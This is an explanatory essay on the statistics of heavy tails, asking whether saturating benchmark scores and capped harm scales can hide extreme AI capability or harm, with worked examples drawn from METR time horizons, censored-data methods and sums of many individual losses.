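# Do capped benchmark scores hide heavy tails in AI capability and harm?

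## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a system completes, so no system can score above 100%. Scales that grade harm usually have a top mark as well, such as level five of five. A measure's ceiling is the highest value it can record, and anything beyond the ceiling gets that same value. How much this matters for AI depends on how much lies beyond the ceiling, which is a question for the statistics of extremes.

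Suppose two AI systems take a test of 100 short questions, each of which takes a person about six seconds. The answer key is wrong for one question. Both systems lose the mark on that question, answer the other 99 correctly, and score 99%. On longer work, one system completes half of the tasks that take a human expert 100 minutes, while the other completes half of the tasks that take an expert 10,000 minutes, which is about 167 hours or a month of full-time work.

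The example is invented, but its elements are common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can hold scores at a plateau below 100%, and that a single benchmark can miss even major differences in capability. The figures of 100 and 10,000 minutes are time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both systems in the example are above that range, so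 the hundredfold gap between them reflects a large difference in capability.

### Tails, tail index and moments

A distribution describes how often each value of a quantity occurs. Its tail is the far end, where values are large and rare. Statisticians usually describe a tail by the chance P(X > x) that a randomly drawn value X exceeds some level x, and by how fast that chance falls as x grows.

A distribution has a thin tail when the chance of extreme values falls at least exponentially, or is zero past some bound. Human height is an example. Most adults are within a few tens of centimetres of each other in height, and Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives 272 cm and 57 cm for the tallest and shortest men on record, a ratio of 4.8. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. For that distribution, Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*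 (2020) puts the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean at 0.00135, and the chance of more than six at about one in a billion. Doubling the distance from three to six therefore divides the chance by more than a million.

City size has a heavy tail. In the 2000 census New York had 8 million people, and the smallest American town that Newman could find in the record books had 52. A bell curve cannot produce such a spread. According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which uses cities as a warm-up example, New York lies more than a dozen standard deviations above the mean of the 600 largest US cities, and a normal distribution would lead one to expect a largest city about the size of Indianapolis, with some 780,000 people. A power law fits far better. In its simplest form, for values above a starting point m,

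P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Newman fits US cities of more than 40,000 people with an exponent of 2.30. This is the exponent of the density, the curve that a histogram approximates, and the tail index is one less, 1.30. At this index, cities above any given size are about twenty times as common as cities above ten times that size. The ratio is the same starting from 100,000 people or from a million, whereas for heights, each equal step up reduces the number of people above it by a larger factor than the step before.

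The index describes only the far end of the distribution. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) points out that many studies of city size include only cities above some population threshold, because smaller ones do not fit the power law, and that researchers choose the threshold separately for each study.

Moments are averages of powers of a quantity. The first moment is the mean, the average of X; the second is the average of X squared, from which the variance follows. With a power law, the moment of order p is finite only when p is smaller than α. For example, the density falls like x^(−α−1), so each value's contribution to the mean, which is x times its density, falls like x^(−α). The sum of these contributions over all values is finite only if α is above 1. City sizes have a fitted α of 1.30, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. For the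 severity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths relative to population, Newman's fit gives an α of only 0.80, so even the mean is infinite. Any actual list of wars has a finite average, but it is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because a single enormous value occasionally raises the average sharply.

A quantity has bounded support when it always stays within a fixed interval, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage. All moments of such a quantity are finite. The bounds therefore give a percentage score a thin tail, even if the underlying ability follows a power law. *Where Do Thin Tails Come From?* (Taleb, 2013) describes this effect for dose-response curves.

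Many statisticians call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than an exponential. This definition includes the log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), whose moments are all finite. Taleb's 2020 book avoids the term "heavy tails" because it is ambiguous. A narrower definition, which counts only power-law tails, suits the question about AI scores better because a power law can lack a finite mean or variance. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Taleb warns that a log-normal with high variance behaves much like a very heavy-tailed distribution.

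### Three curves that flatten

The exposure, X, is the underlying quantity. It may be ability measured in task-hours, the number of attempts at an attack, or the number of people a product reaches. The outcome, Y, is a score or an amount of harm. A saturating curve maps X to Y and flattens towards a maximum as X grows.

The Hill curve comes from biochemistry, where Archibald Hill used it to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen:

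Y = X^n / (K^n + X^n)

K is the exposure at which Y reaches half its maximum, and n sets the steepness of the curve. With n = 1, Y is 0.5 at K, 0.91 at ten times K and 0.999 at a thousand times K. With n = 4, Y is already 0.9999 at ten times K.

The logistic curve has a similar shape but runs on differences where the Hill curve runs on ratios:

Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(X − c)))

Here c is the exposure at the halfway point and b is the steepness. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Hill formula by X^n gives 1 / (1 + (K/X)^n), and (K/X)^n equals exp(−n(ln X − ln K)). A Hill curve is therefore a logistic curve in the logarithm of X, with b = n and c = ln K. Wang (2024), in *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve*, states this conversion for responses to drugs and hormones.

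The cap is the crudest of the three:

Y = min(X, c)

In this formula, c is the ceiling. Y equals X when X is below c and stays at c however far X rises above it. A severity scale whose top level is "more than a hundred deaths" works the same way.

AI researchers use all three, sometimes without naming them. Ho and colleagues start with a cap, assuming that accuracy rises linearly with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and then smooth the corners into a logistic curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's time horizon, models success as a logistic curve in the logarithm of the horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. For tasks of one length, that is a Hill curve in the horizon, with K equal to the task's length. In the paper's results, the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%, which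 implies an n between about 0.8 and 1.

In the opening case, let n = 1 and let each question take six seconds. Under these formulas, the system with the 100-minute horizon has an exposure of a thousand times K and should answer 99.9% of sound questions correctly. The system with the 10,000-minute horizon should answer 99.999% correctly. Over a hundred questions, the expected difference is about a tenth of a mark, far less than the one mark both systems lose to the faulty answer key.

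The choice of unit for X affects how heavy its tail is. Ho and colleagues place AI models on a single capability scale, on which the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. They also estimate a formula that converts capability C into a time horizon, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), so a year of progress multiplies the horizon by 7.6. A hundredfold difference in horizon corresponds to only 1.25 capability units, slightly more than the distance they find between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If capability scores had an exponential tail, which counts as thin, time horizons would have a heavy, power-law tail. Neither scale is the true one, so anyone who claims that ability is heavy-tailed has to name the unit and give some reason why work or harm should accumulate in it.

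### Five distributions that are easy to confuse

A claim about a tail also has to name what varies. Discussions of extreme AI outcomes tend to run together at least five distributions.

One distribution is over tasks, which vary in length and difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample from a hidden distribution of all the questions in a field. It notes that the sample is not random, because designers pick questions with clear and checkable answers. It describes difficulty as roughly log-normal, with a long right tail of questions that few experts can answer. The choice of questions can therefore leave much of the tail out of a test before any AI system takes it.

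A heavy tail can also occur across prompts, when the model stays the same and the wording of the request changes. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A few prompts may have a far higher probability than the rest.

The distribution over models is a separate one. METR's 2025 paper reports time horizons from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, but those models came out about six years apart, so the spread is mostly a trend over time. Models released around the same time can be much closer in capability. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon under their formula.

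The number of people reached forms a fourth distribution, and other technologies offer strong precedents for it. Newman shows how many calls each of 51 million AT&T customers received on a single day. The busiest phone number received 375,746 calls, and the distribution had a tail index of 1.22.

Last come incidents, which vary in deaths, money lost or systems damaged, as wars and terrorist attacks do.

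A heavy tail in one of these need not produce a heavy tail in another. If a few rare prompts reliably draw dangerous advice from a model, but each answer reaches one person who can do little with it, the failure rate varies greatly across prompts while every incident is small. Another model could make the same mistake at the same low rate on every prompt, so that nothing stands out in testing. If one company builds that model into software that runs hospitals or power grids, the shared mistake can cause a very large incident. The size of that incident depends on how many people rely on the software, which no test of the model measures.

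### Instrument saturation and response saturation

Y can flatten for two reasons, which have opposite consequences. In instrument saturation, the measure stops rising while the real quantity keeps rising. In response saturation, the real effect stops rising.

METR ran into instrument saturation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the resulting estimate of its time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model failed too few tasks for METR to put much of an upper bound on its ability, which extended beyond what the suite could measure.

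The standard example of response saturation is the effect of a drug. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* describes the effect as growing with the dose until it reaches a plateau, where more of the drug adds little. Harm can also saturate. Taleb remarks in the 2013 paper that harm goes flat "when something is totally broken". For example, an attacker who has already copied every record in a database gains nothing from a better tool for copying records.

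Instrument saturation, which hides risk, and response saturation, which limits it, can both follow the same Hill curve with the same K and n, so the shape of the curve cannot show which one is present. Each AI score and each harm scale has to be checked separately against a second measure with more room at the top, such as a set of longer tasks, or a count of deaths or dollars in place of a five-point grade. METR did this in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

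Response saturation can also hold at one level and fail at the next. A fraud can take no more from a victim than the victim owns, which limits the loss per person. The number of victims is limited too, but that limit may be the population of a country, so total losses could still far exceed any on record.

### The claim under test

The worry about capped AI scores is justified only if three things are true: the exposure has a heavy tail, the measure saturates while the exposure keeps rising, and someone, perhaps a developer or a regulator, infers from the measure that extreme outcomes are unlikely or mild.

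If the tail is thin, a ceiling hides little. A height chart that stops at two metres understates the tallest man on record by only 72 cm. City sizes have a heavy tail, so a census form that stopped at 100,000 inhabitants would record New York at an eightieth of its size. The errors would also fall where most people live, since Newman calculates that the largest tenth of US cities house about 60% of the country's population. If the measure does not saturate, the data include the extremes, as the real census includes New York. A saturated score does no damage if nobody draws the comforting inference from it. An evaluator who sees 99% and concludes that the test has become too easy has read the score correctly.

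Each statement also needs its own kind of evidence. A heavy tail can be detected only with measurements that have no ceiling, and many are needed because the values that matter are rare. Saturation is demonstrated when a longer test separates systems that tied on a shorter one. Evidence of the inference comes from documents, such as a safety policy that sets a threshold at a particular test score. Saturation is by far the easiest of the three to demonstrate for AI benchmarks, but demonstrating it gives no information about the shape of the tail above the ceiling.

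## What a saturating curve does to a power law

A bounded score has a thin tail, but a heavy tail in the exposure can still affect how scores are distributed just below the ceiling. The size of this effect depends on how the curve approaches its maximum, and it can be calculated exactly for the Hill curve, the logistic curve and the hard cap.

### Taleb's bounded responses

Most research on heavy tails starts from ordinary random fluctuation and looks for a mechanism that makes large values more common. In a 2013 paper marked as a very preliminary version, Taleb instead took power-law exposures as the default and asked where thin tails come from. He proposed that they arise because natural systems respond to an exposure only up to a limit. Human height and weight were among his motivating cases, because their bell curves are hard to explain by a random walk, a process of many small random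 steps.

The paper's response curve is a sum of logistic curves, each with its own height, steepness and position. Unlike a single logistic, a sum of two can rise and then fall at high doses, as when a medicine becomes harmful.

Taleb modeled the exposure with a Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail on each side. He set the tail index to 3, drew a million values and passed them through three response curves. He compared the samples by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and rare extreme values raise it. At a tail index of 3 the fourth moment is infinite, so the true kurtosis is too, though any finite sample has a finite kurtosis. The raw sample had a kurtosis of 86.4, and the three transformed samples had 8.8, 4.1 and 4.2.

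The sample kurtosis of 86.4 is unreliable, because another million draws could give a very different figure. Sample kurtosis can depend almost entirely on one value. Taleb reports in his 2020 book that a single observation supplied 94% of the kurtosis in 46 years of silver prices. The direction of the change is still certain, because a bounded quantity cannot have infinite kurtosis. The bounds also prove that the tails became thin. The kurtosis results alone would not prove this, because they fall between 4 and 9, still above the bell curve's 3.

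Taleb found that probability piled up near the two bounds, which a smooth saturating curve approaches but never reaches. He also found that kurtosis fell further when the exposure had a wider spread. The book compares the result to the arcsine distribution, whose density is highest at both ends and lowest in the middle.

A curve can produce thin tails without having an upper bound. The 2013 paper derives one that turns a Student t exposure into an exact bell curve by mapping each exposure to the bell-curve value at the same percentile. The curve never stops rising, but it rises ever more slowly. An exposure exceeded in one case in 10,000 maps to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and one exceeded in one case in a million maps to 4.8, however far apart the two exposures were.

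The saturation described so far occurs in the natural response itself, not because of a faulty instrument, and Taleb's later work on medicine treats it the same way. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, applies the same curves to doses and requires the response to be a precise quantity, such as a difference in life expectancy. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, state that a bounded S-shaped response necessarily has thinner tails than the exposure. A response that keeps growing may keep the exposure's heavy tail. Even a real limit can be very high, as in a pandemic, where the limit on deaths is the world's population.

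In his book, Taleb advises readers to study F(X), the effect that X has on them, rather than X itself, because they can understand and alter F more easily. The advice is reassuring when F is a patient's response to a drug and that response saturates. It does not carry over to benchmark scores, because a benchmark score and the damage a system can do are different functions of X.

### The Hill curve keeps the tail index

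Let the exposure X follow the simple power law from the previous section, with minimum m and tail index α, so that P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. The Hill curve turns X into a score Y = X^n / (K^n + X^n). The distance from the ceiling, or shortfall, is

1 − Y = K^n / (K^n + X^n) = 1 / (1 + (X/K)^n)

The shortfall is below some small number u exactly when 1 + (X/K)^n is above 1/u. Solving for X gives the condition

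X > K × (1/u − 1)^(1/n)

The power law supplies the chance of that event, provided the right-hand side is at least m:

P(1 − Y < u) = (m/K)^α × (u / (1 − u))^(α/n)

When u is small, 1 − u is nearly 1, which leaves

P(1 − Y < u) ≈ (m/K)^α × u^(α/n)

This is also a power law, but in the distance to the ceiling. Its exponent is α/n, where α is the original tail index. The curve compresses an unlimited range of exposures into a narrow range of scores but preserves the information about them, so an analyst who knew n and could measure the scores finely enough could recover α.

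Extreme value theory describes the far end of a distribution by one number, the extreme value index. The index is 1/α for a power law and zero for the normal and the log-normal, and a negative index means the distribution has a finite maximum. *Tauberian Korevaar*, a 2022 survey, describes the negative case as a power tail to the left of the endpoint. One can find the index of a bounded variable by taking the reciprocal of its distance from the maximum. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) explains that this reciprocal has the same index with the opposite sign. For the score, the reciprocal is 1 + (X/K)^n. Taleb's book proves that raising a power-law variable to the power n divides its tail index by n, so the reciprocal has tail index α/n and extreme value index n/α. The score's own index is therefore −n/α.

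If α = 1.5, m = 1, K = 10 and n = 2, and the abilities of a very large population of AI systems follow this power law, one system in 10,000 has an exposure above 464 and one in a million has an exposure above 10,000. The second level is more than 21 times the first, but the score is 0.99954 at the first and 0.999999 at the second. On a 500-item test, the expected difference between systems at these two levels is 0.23 of an item, and the weaker system would get every item right about 79% of the time.

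The same figures confirm the index. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (2026) restates the classical result that, for a bounded variable, the distance from the endpoint to the value exceeded with chance 1/t shrinks like t to the power of the extreme value index. Reducing the chance from one in 10,000 to one in a million multiplies t by 100. The index is −2/1.5, or about −1.33, so the distance should shrink by a factor of 100^(2/1.5), or about 464. It shrinks from 0.000464 to 0.000001, as predicted.

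Whether scores crowd near the ceiling depends on the ratio of α to n. The density of the shortfall u is proportional to u^(α/n − 1). If α is below n, as in the example, the density grows without limit as u approaches zero, and scores pile up near the ceiling. If α is above n, the density falls to zero there, and scores become sparse near the ceiling. Steepness depends partly on test design. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the slope of a benchmark's curve reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, so a benchmark with tasks of very similar difficulty has a steep curve.

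METR's success curves imply an n of only about 0.8 to 1, so on tasks of one length a heap would require a tail index below 1, which means the ability distribution would have an infinite mean. With n = 1 in the worked example, the two systems would miss an expected 10.5 and 0.5 items out of 500, a difference that is easy to detect. Much of the near-tie in the example therefore comes from its steeper curve. A cluster of top scores is weak evidence of a heavy tail in any case, because an easy test also produces a cluster whenever most systems are well above K, even if their abilities hardly vary.

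### A logistic in X, and a hard cap

A logistic curve that runs on X itself, and not on its logarithm, closes the gap to the ceiling much faster. Its shortfall is 1 / (1 + exp(b(X − c))), and the same steps as before give

P(1 − Y < u) = (m / (c + (1/b) × ln((1 − u)/u)))^α

For very small u, this chance is close to (bm / ln(1/u))^α. It now depends on the logarithm of u, so making u a thousand times smaller barely reduces it.

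With b = 0.2 and c = 10, the logistic has the same midpoint as the Hill curve in the example and the same slope there, but for the same exposures, scores pile up far more sharply at the ceiling. An exposure of 100 scores 0.990 on the Hill curve and 0.99999998 on the logistic. Under the Hill curve, about one system in 5,600 scores within a thousandth of the ceiling, and only 0.6% of those score within a millionth of it. Under the logistic, one system in 300 scores within a thousandth, and 42% of those score within a millionth.

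The reason is that, for large X, the reciprocal of the shortfall is close to exp(b(X − c)), the exponential of a power-law variable. Taleb's book calls this distribution the log-Pareto and the "mother of all fat tails", because none of its moments exist, whatever the value of α. Its tail is too heavy to have an ordinary extreme value index. In principle, α can still be recovered from the logistic scores, but this requires distinguishing shortfalls such as 10^−39 and 10^−868, the approximate values for the exposures of 464 and 10,000.

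A hard cap removes even more information about the tail. Suppose X follows a power law with minimum m and tail exponent α, and the benchmark reports Y = min(X, c). The distribution below c is unchanged, but all the probability above c, which totals (m/c)^α, is moved to c itself. With α = 1.5, m = 1 and a cap of 100, that total is 0.001. It gives the share of systems above the cap but not how far above it they are, since an exposure of 101 and one of a million are both recorded as 100.

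### How many items it takes to see the difference

No real test records a score to six decimal places. A test of 500 items has only 501 possible scores, so the part of the Hill curve that contains the tail covers only a handful of them.

Suppose a system answers N items independently, and each item has the same Hill curve. The share of correct answers then varies around Y with a standard error of sqrt(Y(1 − Y)/N). To convert this into uncertainty about ability, divide by the slope of the curve. In the logarithm of X the slope is n × Y(1 − Y), so

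standard error of ln X = 1 / (n × sqrt(N × Y(1 − Y)))

With n = 2 and N = 500, the standard error is about 0.04 at Y = 0.5, so the test measures X to within about 5%. At Y = 0.999 the standard error is 0.71, which is a factor of two in either direction. Measuring X there as precisely as 500 items do at Y = 0.5 would take about 125,000 items of the same difficulty.

| Share of systems above this exposure | Exposure X | Score Y | Expected wrong answers in 500 | Standard error of ln X |
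|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21.5 | 0.823 | 89 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.990 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 464 | 0.99954 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.999999 | 0.0005 | 22 |

The formula is only a guide in the last two rows, because it assumes enough wrong answers to estimate a rate. With no wrong answers, the estimate of X has no upper limit. A perfect score on 500 items shows with 95% confidence that X is above about 129, but it fits an exposure of 464, 10,000 or ten million equally well.

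The formula above is a special case of one from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. In these models, an item's Fisher information measures how much it contributes to the estimate of ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error as one over the square root of the total information. An item is most informative when the chance of success is 0.5 and contributes almost nothing when success is nearly certain. With ln X as the ability scale, the information per item is n² × Y(1 − Y), which gives the expression above.

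This loss occurs in actual AI benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated the information each item provides at five levels of ability, from the weakest model in the data to the strongest. A large fraction of items provided practically none, especially at the two extremes. Averaging over the uncertainty about each item's difficulty largely avoided these near-zero values, since an item that looks too easy might be harder than estimated. This is a reasonable way to choose items, but it cannot help if the items really are too easy.

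Harder items can separate the two systems. Raising K from 10 to 1,000 in the worked example changes their scores from 0.99954 and 0.999999 to 0.18 and 0.99, a gap that a few dozen items would detect. Adaptive tests apply this by choosing each item to suit the current estimate of a system's ability, so they work until that ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest item in the bank.

### Two tails above one cap

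More data cannot make up for a hard cap in the same way. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit, and even a large number of censored values doesn't show how far beyond the limit they lie.

The power law from the example, with α = 1.5 and m = 1, has a median of 1.59, and one value in 1,000 is above 100. A log-normal distribution matches it at both points if the logarithm of X has a mean of 0.462 and a standard deviation of 1.341. Under a cap of 100, both distributions produce top marks in one case out of 1,000. Above the cap they quickly diverge, and one case in a million exceeds 10,000 for the power law but about 930 for the log-normal. The average of all values above the cap is 300 for the power law and about 156 for the log-normal. The power law also has infinite variance, while the log-normal's variance is finite.

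One objection to this comparison is that the two curves also differ below the cap. About 37% of the log-normal lies below 1, where the power law has nothing, and the log-normal's 99th percentile is 36, compared with 21.5 for the power law. Anyone with a few hundred observations would see which curve fits better, and might then extend it past 100.

Suppose a hybrid distribution follows the power law up to 100 and the log-normal above it, where both have 0.1% of their probability. The hybrid matches the power law below the cap and produces the same share of top marks, but its one-in-a-million value is 930, the same as the log-normal's. No sample of capped data, however large, could distinguish the hybrid from the pure power law. Extending the fitted curve past the cap therefore assumes that the same pattern continues there, which may well be true but cannot be confirmed from the capped data.

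Uncapped data are often inconclusive too. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tested 24 data sets that people had proposed as power laws. The log-normal remained a plausible alternative for all but one, the data on HTTP connections. The sizes of cities and the severity of wars and terrorist attacks, for example, were consistent with both a power law and a log-normal.

*Bounds on inequality with incomplete data* (Banks, Glinnan and Komarova, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter when estimating inequality in household savings. It used an English survey of older people in which some respondents gave an exact figure and others only a range, with the top range open-ended. The researchers fitted a log-normal and a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible family that includes power-law tails. They filled in the missing amounts from each and computed the Gini coefficient,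 a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. With the top range closed at 300,000, both models gave coefficients of about 0.76. With it left open, both produced far more extreme results. The fitted Pareto had an infinite mean, and the log-normal had a 99.9th percentile roughly 8,000 times its median. Banks and colleagues concluded that the assumed formula was driving these estimates and that the data contained no information to correct it.

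Their paper separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single error bar can easily merge. Sampling uncertainty shrinks with more observations. Identification uncertainty comes from what the measurement never recorded, so more observations don't change it. The standard error of 0.71 at a score of 0.999 is sampling uncertainty, which a longer test reduces. The gap between 930 and 10,000 above a cap is identification uncertainty, which only a measurement with a higher ceiling can reduce.

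### What a fit to censored data has to assume

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because surveys often replace very high incomes with a fixed top figure to protect privacy. In the US Current Population Survey for 2019, this cap was $310,000 and affected 0.58% of people aged 18 to 70. Wang and Xiao (2020), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, accept that data below a cap cannot alone identify what lies above it. They say the tail can still be estimated if a known family of distributions approximates it well and the cap censors only a small share of the sample.

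Their method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the large values below the cap and also uses the number of values that reached it. The estimate above the cap therefore depends on assuming that the tail follows this family of distributions. That is a weaker assumption than a formula for the whole distribution, which can fail badly at the far end. Their example is a normal distribution and a Student t with a tail index of 20, which look almost identical in the middle but have substantially different extremes.

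A cap can matter even when it censors only a small share of the values. In the study's simulations, censoring 0.1% of the values, the same share as in the example above, distorted standard estimates of the tail index. The study also re-examined data on economic disasters, defined as falls of more than 10% in a country's annual output or consumption. The data covered 36 countries from 1870 to 2005, but four had no figures for the Second World War because of fighting or the collapse of the government. These gaps made up about 0.1% of the observations and probably included the worst disasters. Allowing for them made the estimated tail significantly heavier.

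The assumed tail index, α, also determines the average above the cap. *Measuring wage inequality under right censoring* (2020) uses a power law to fill in missing wages. Under a power law, the average above the cap is the cap multiplied by α / (α − 1). This is twice the cap at α = 2, three times at 1.5 and eleven times at 1.1. The average grows without limit as α approaches 1, so a modest error in estimating α from data below the cap can produce a very large error in the total above it.

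A tail can sometimes be estimated from capped data if the cap varies from case to case. Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou (2008), in *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*, analysed the survival times of 2,754 Australian men with AIDS, of whom 1,708 had died by the end of the observation period. The other survival times were censored at different points. Their correction divides the usual estimate of the extreme value index by the share of uncensored cases among the longest recorded times. In this data set, it made a difference of about ten years to the estimated survival time that one man in 1,000 would exceed. The method assumes that the limits are independent of the true values and extend as far as they do. When the quantity has a heavy tail but the limits are bounded, Einmahl and colleagues describe the data as completely censored, "where estimation is impossible". With a fixed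 cap, for example, all the largest recorded values are censored, so the correction would divide by zero.

With benchmark scores, the analyst has to know the curve as well as the tail. To recover α from scores on a Hill curve, the analyst needs the right value of n and the exact ceiling. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom can apply their transformation to a variable with a finite maximum only when they know that maximum. On a benchmark with faulty answer keys, the highest attainable score may be 0.99 or 0.97, and nobody knows it exactly. An error of one percentage point in that score is more than twenty times the distance between 0.99954 and 1.

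Small samples are a practical obstacle too. Wang and Xiao recommend their main method when at least 250 observations lie in the tail below the cap, and a different one for smaller samples. Fithian's analysis of time horizons had 26 AI systems. Those systems were also not independent draws from one population, since developers build new models on the methods and often the data of earlier ones. Varying ceilings would not be independent of capability, because designers usually write a harder benchmark after the strongest systems have reached the top of the old one.

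## When the heavy tail survives, and when correction invents one

A saturating curve hides a heavy tail only where it flattens near the maximum score. On a new, very difficult test, even the strongest systems may score only a few percent, and in that range the same curve makes the tail look heavier than it is.

### Scores far below the midpoint

When X is much smaller than K, the Hill score is close to (X/K)^n. With n = 2 and X at a third of K, the approximation gives 0.111 and the exact curve gives 0.100. X^n has a tail index of α/n, so low scores follow

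P(Y > y) ≈ (m/K)^α × y^(−α/n)

Let α = 3, m = 1, K = 100 and n = 2. One system in 125 has an exposure above 5, and one in 8,000 has an exposure above 20. These exposures differ by a factor of 4, but their scores, 0.0025 and 0.038, differ by a factor of 15. The tail index is 3 for the exposures and 1.5 for the scores. An analyst who treated the scores as a direct measure of ability would infer an infinite variance, although the true variance is finite.

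This power law covers only part of the range, because the curve bends as X approaches K. The ceiling of 1 still keeps every moment of the score finite. Even if the shape of the ability distribution never changes, benchmark scores can therefore exaggerate the tail in the benchmark's first year, when nearly every system is far below K, and hide it a few years later, when the leading systems have passed K.

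The exaggeration also requires n above 1. METR's success curves imply an n of 0.8 to 1, which would turn an index of 3 into one between 3 and 3.75, so the tail would look about as heavy in the scores as it is, or slightly thinner.

If Y is a real effect rather than a score, it needs no correction, because damage that grows with the square of exposure really does have half the exposure's tail index. Taleb and West study such responses in cancer treatment, comparing two equal doses with a high dose followed by a low one. Where the response curve is convex, or getting steeper, the uneven pair has the larger average effect. A Hill curve with n = 2 is convex up to an exposure of 0.58K. With K = 100, two exposures of 20 have an average effect of 0.038, while exposures of 10 and 30 average 0.046. On this part of the curve, variation in exposure raises average harm as well as extreme harm.

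### Capped harm to each person, uncapped totals

A limit on the harm to each person does little to limit the total. Insurers meet this problem with earthquakes. No claim can exceed the value of the insured property, but one earthquake can produce a very large number of claims. Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, work out when the number of claims alone determines the tail of the total. Let N be the number of people harmed, X₁, X₂ and so on the harm to each, and μ the average harm. Their result is that, for large x,

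P(X₁ + … + X_N > x) ≈ P(N > x/μ)

Far out in the tail, total harm is roughly the number of individual harms, N, times the average harm. So if N follows a power law, the total has the same tail index as N.

The result requires the individual harms to be independent draws from one distribution, with a finite moment of some order above 1. N must have a power-law tail or one of similar regularity. Large individual harms must also be much rarer than large values of N, in the sense that x × P(X > x) becomes negligible next to P(N > x) as x grows. A cap on individual harm satisfies this last condition, because P(X > x) is zero above the cap. N may depend on the harms in any way, which suits earthquakes, since a stronger one can damage more houses and damage each house more.

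Robert and Segers extend the result to some counts with thinner tails than a power law, such as log-normal counts. The approximation breaks down once the chance of the count exceeding x falls as fast as exp(−√x), because variation among the individual harms then matters too. If the individual harms also follow a power law, the heavier of the two tails determines the tail of the total.

Suppose an automated fraud takes an average of $200 from each victim and never more than $1,000. Let the number of victims follow a power law with a minimum of 100 and an index of 1.2, which gives a mean of 600 victims and an average total loss of $120,000. The total exceeds $20 million roughly when there are more than 100,000 victims, which has a chance of one in 4,000. The chance of a total above $200 million is one in 63,000. If the number of victims followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, even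 800 victims would be extremely rare. A test that graded the loss to a single victim would give the same result in both cases.

The number of victims might follow a power law for ordinary reasons. Newman describes Reed and Hughes's mechanism, in which groups grow exponentially and each has a fixed chance of dying in any period. If an attack grows at rate b and defenders stop it at rate a, it lasts long enough to reach x people with probability x^(−a/b), so the tail index is a/b. An attack that doubles its victims daily and has an even chance of being stopped each day has an index of 1, and so an infinite mean if nothing else limits the attack. Raising the daily chance of stopping it to three in four raises the index to 2. In this model, faster detection makes the tail thinner, while lowering the limit on the loss per victim only rescales it.

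The tail can also depend on what an observer knows. In another of Robert and Segers's examples, each policyholder's number of claims is thin-tailed for a given risk level, but risk levels vary so widely that the number of claims across all policyholders follows a power law. An insurer therefore faces a heavy-tailed total for each policyholder unless it can observe that person's risk level. Similarly, the number of people harmed by a faulty AI model might be easy to predict for a product with a known number of users, but very hard to predict before anyone knows which products will use the model.

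Since N cannot exceed the population, the mean total is always finite in practice. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (2016) discusses power laws with an upper bound, where the mean is finite even if α is below 1. It describes a method that maps the bounded variable to an unbounded one and fits the tail there, which requires knowing the bound. A finite mean can still be very uncertain. For a power law with a minimum of 1, cut off at a million people, the mean is 145 if α = 0.7, 59 if α = 0.8, and 27 if α = 0.9. Someone who thinks 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely should expect 86, well above the 59 for the midpoint. The 2016 paper makes the general point that uncertainty about α is more likely to raise the true mean than to lower it.

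### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale has no ceiling, yet it also turns a heavy tail into a thin one. If X follows the simple power law with minimum m, then

P(ln(X/m) > y) = P(X > m × e^y) = e^(−αy)

This is an exponential distribution with rate α. Its mean is 1/α, so the average logarithm gives the tail index directly.

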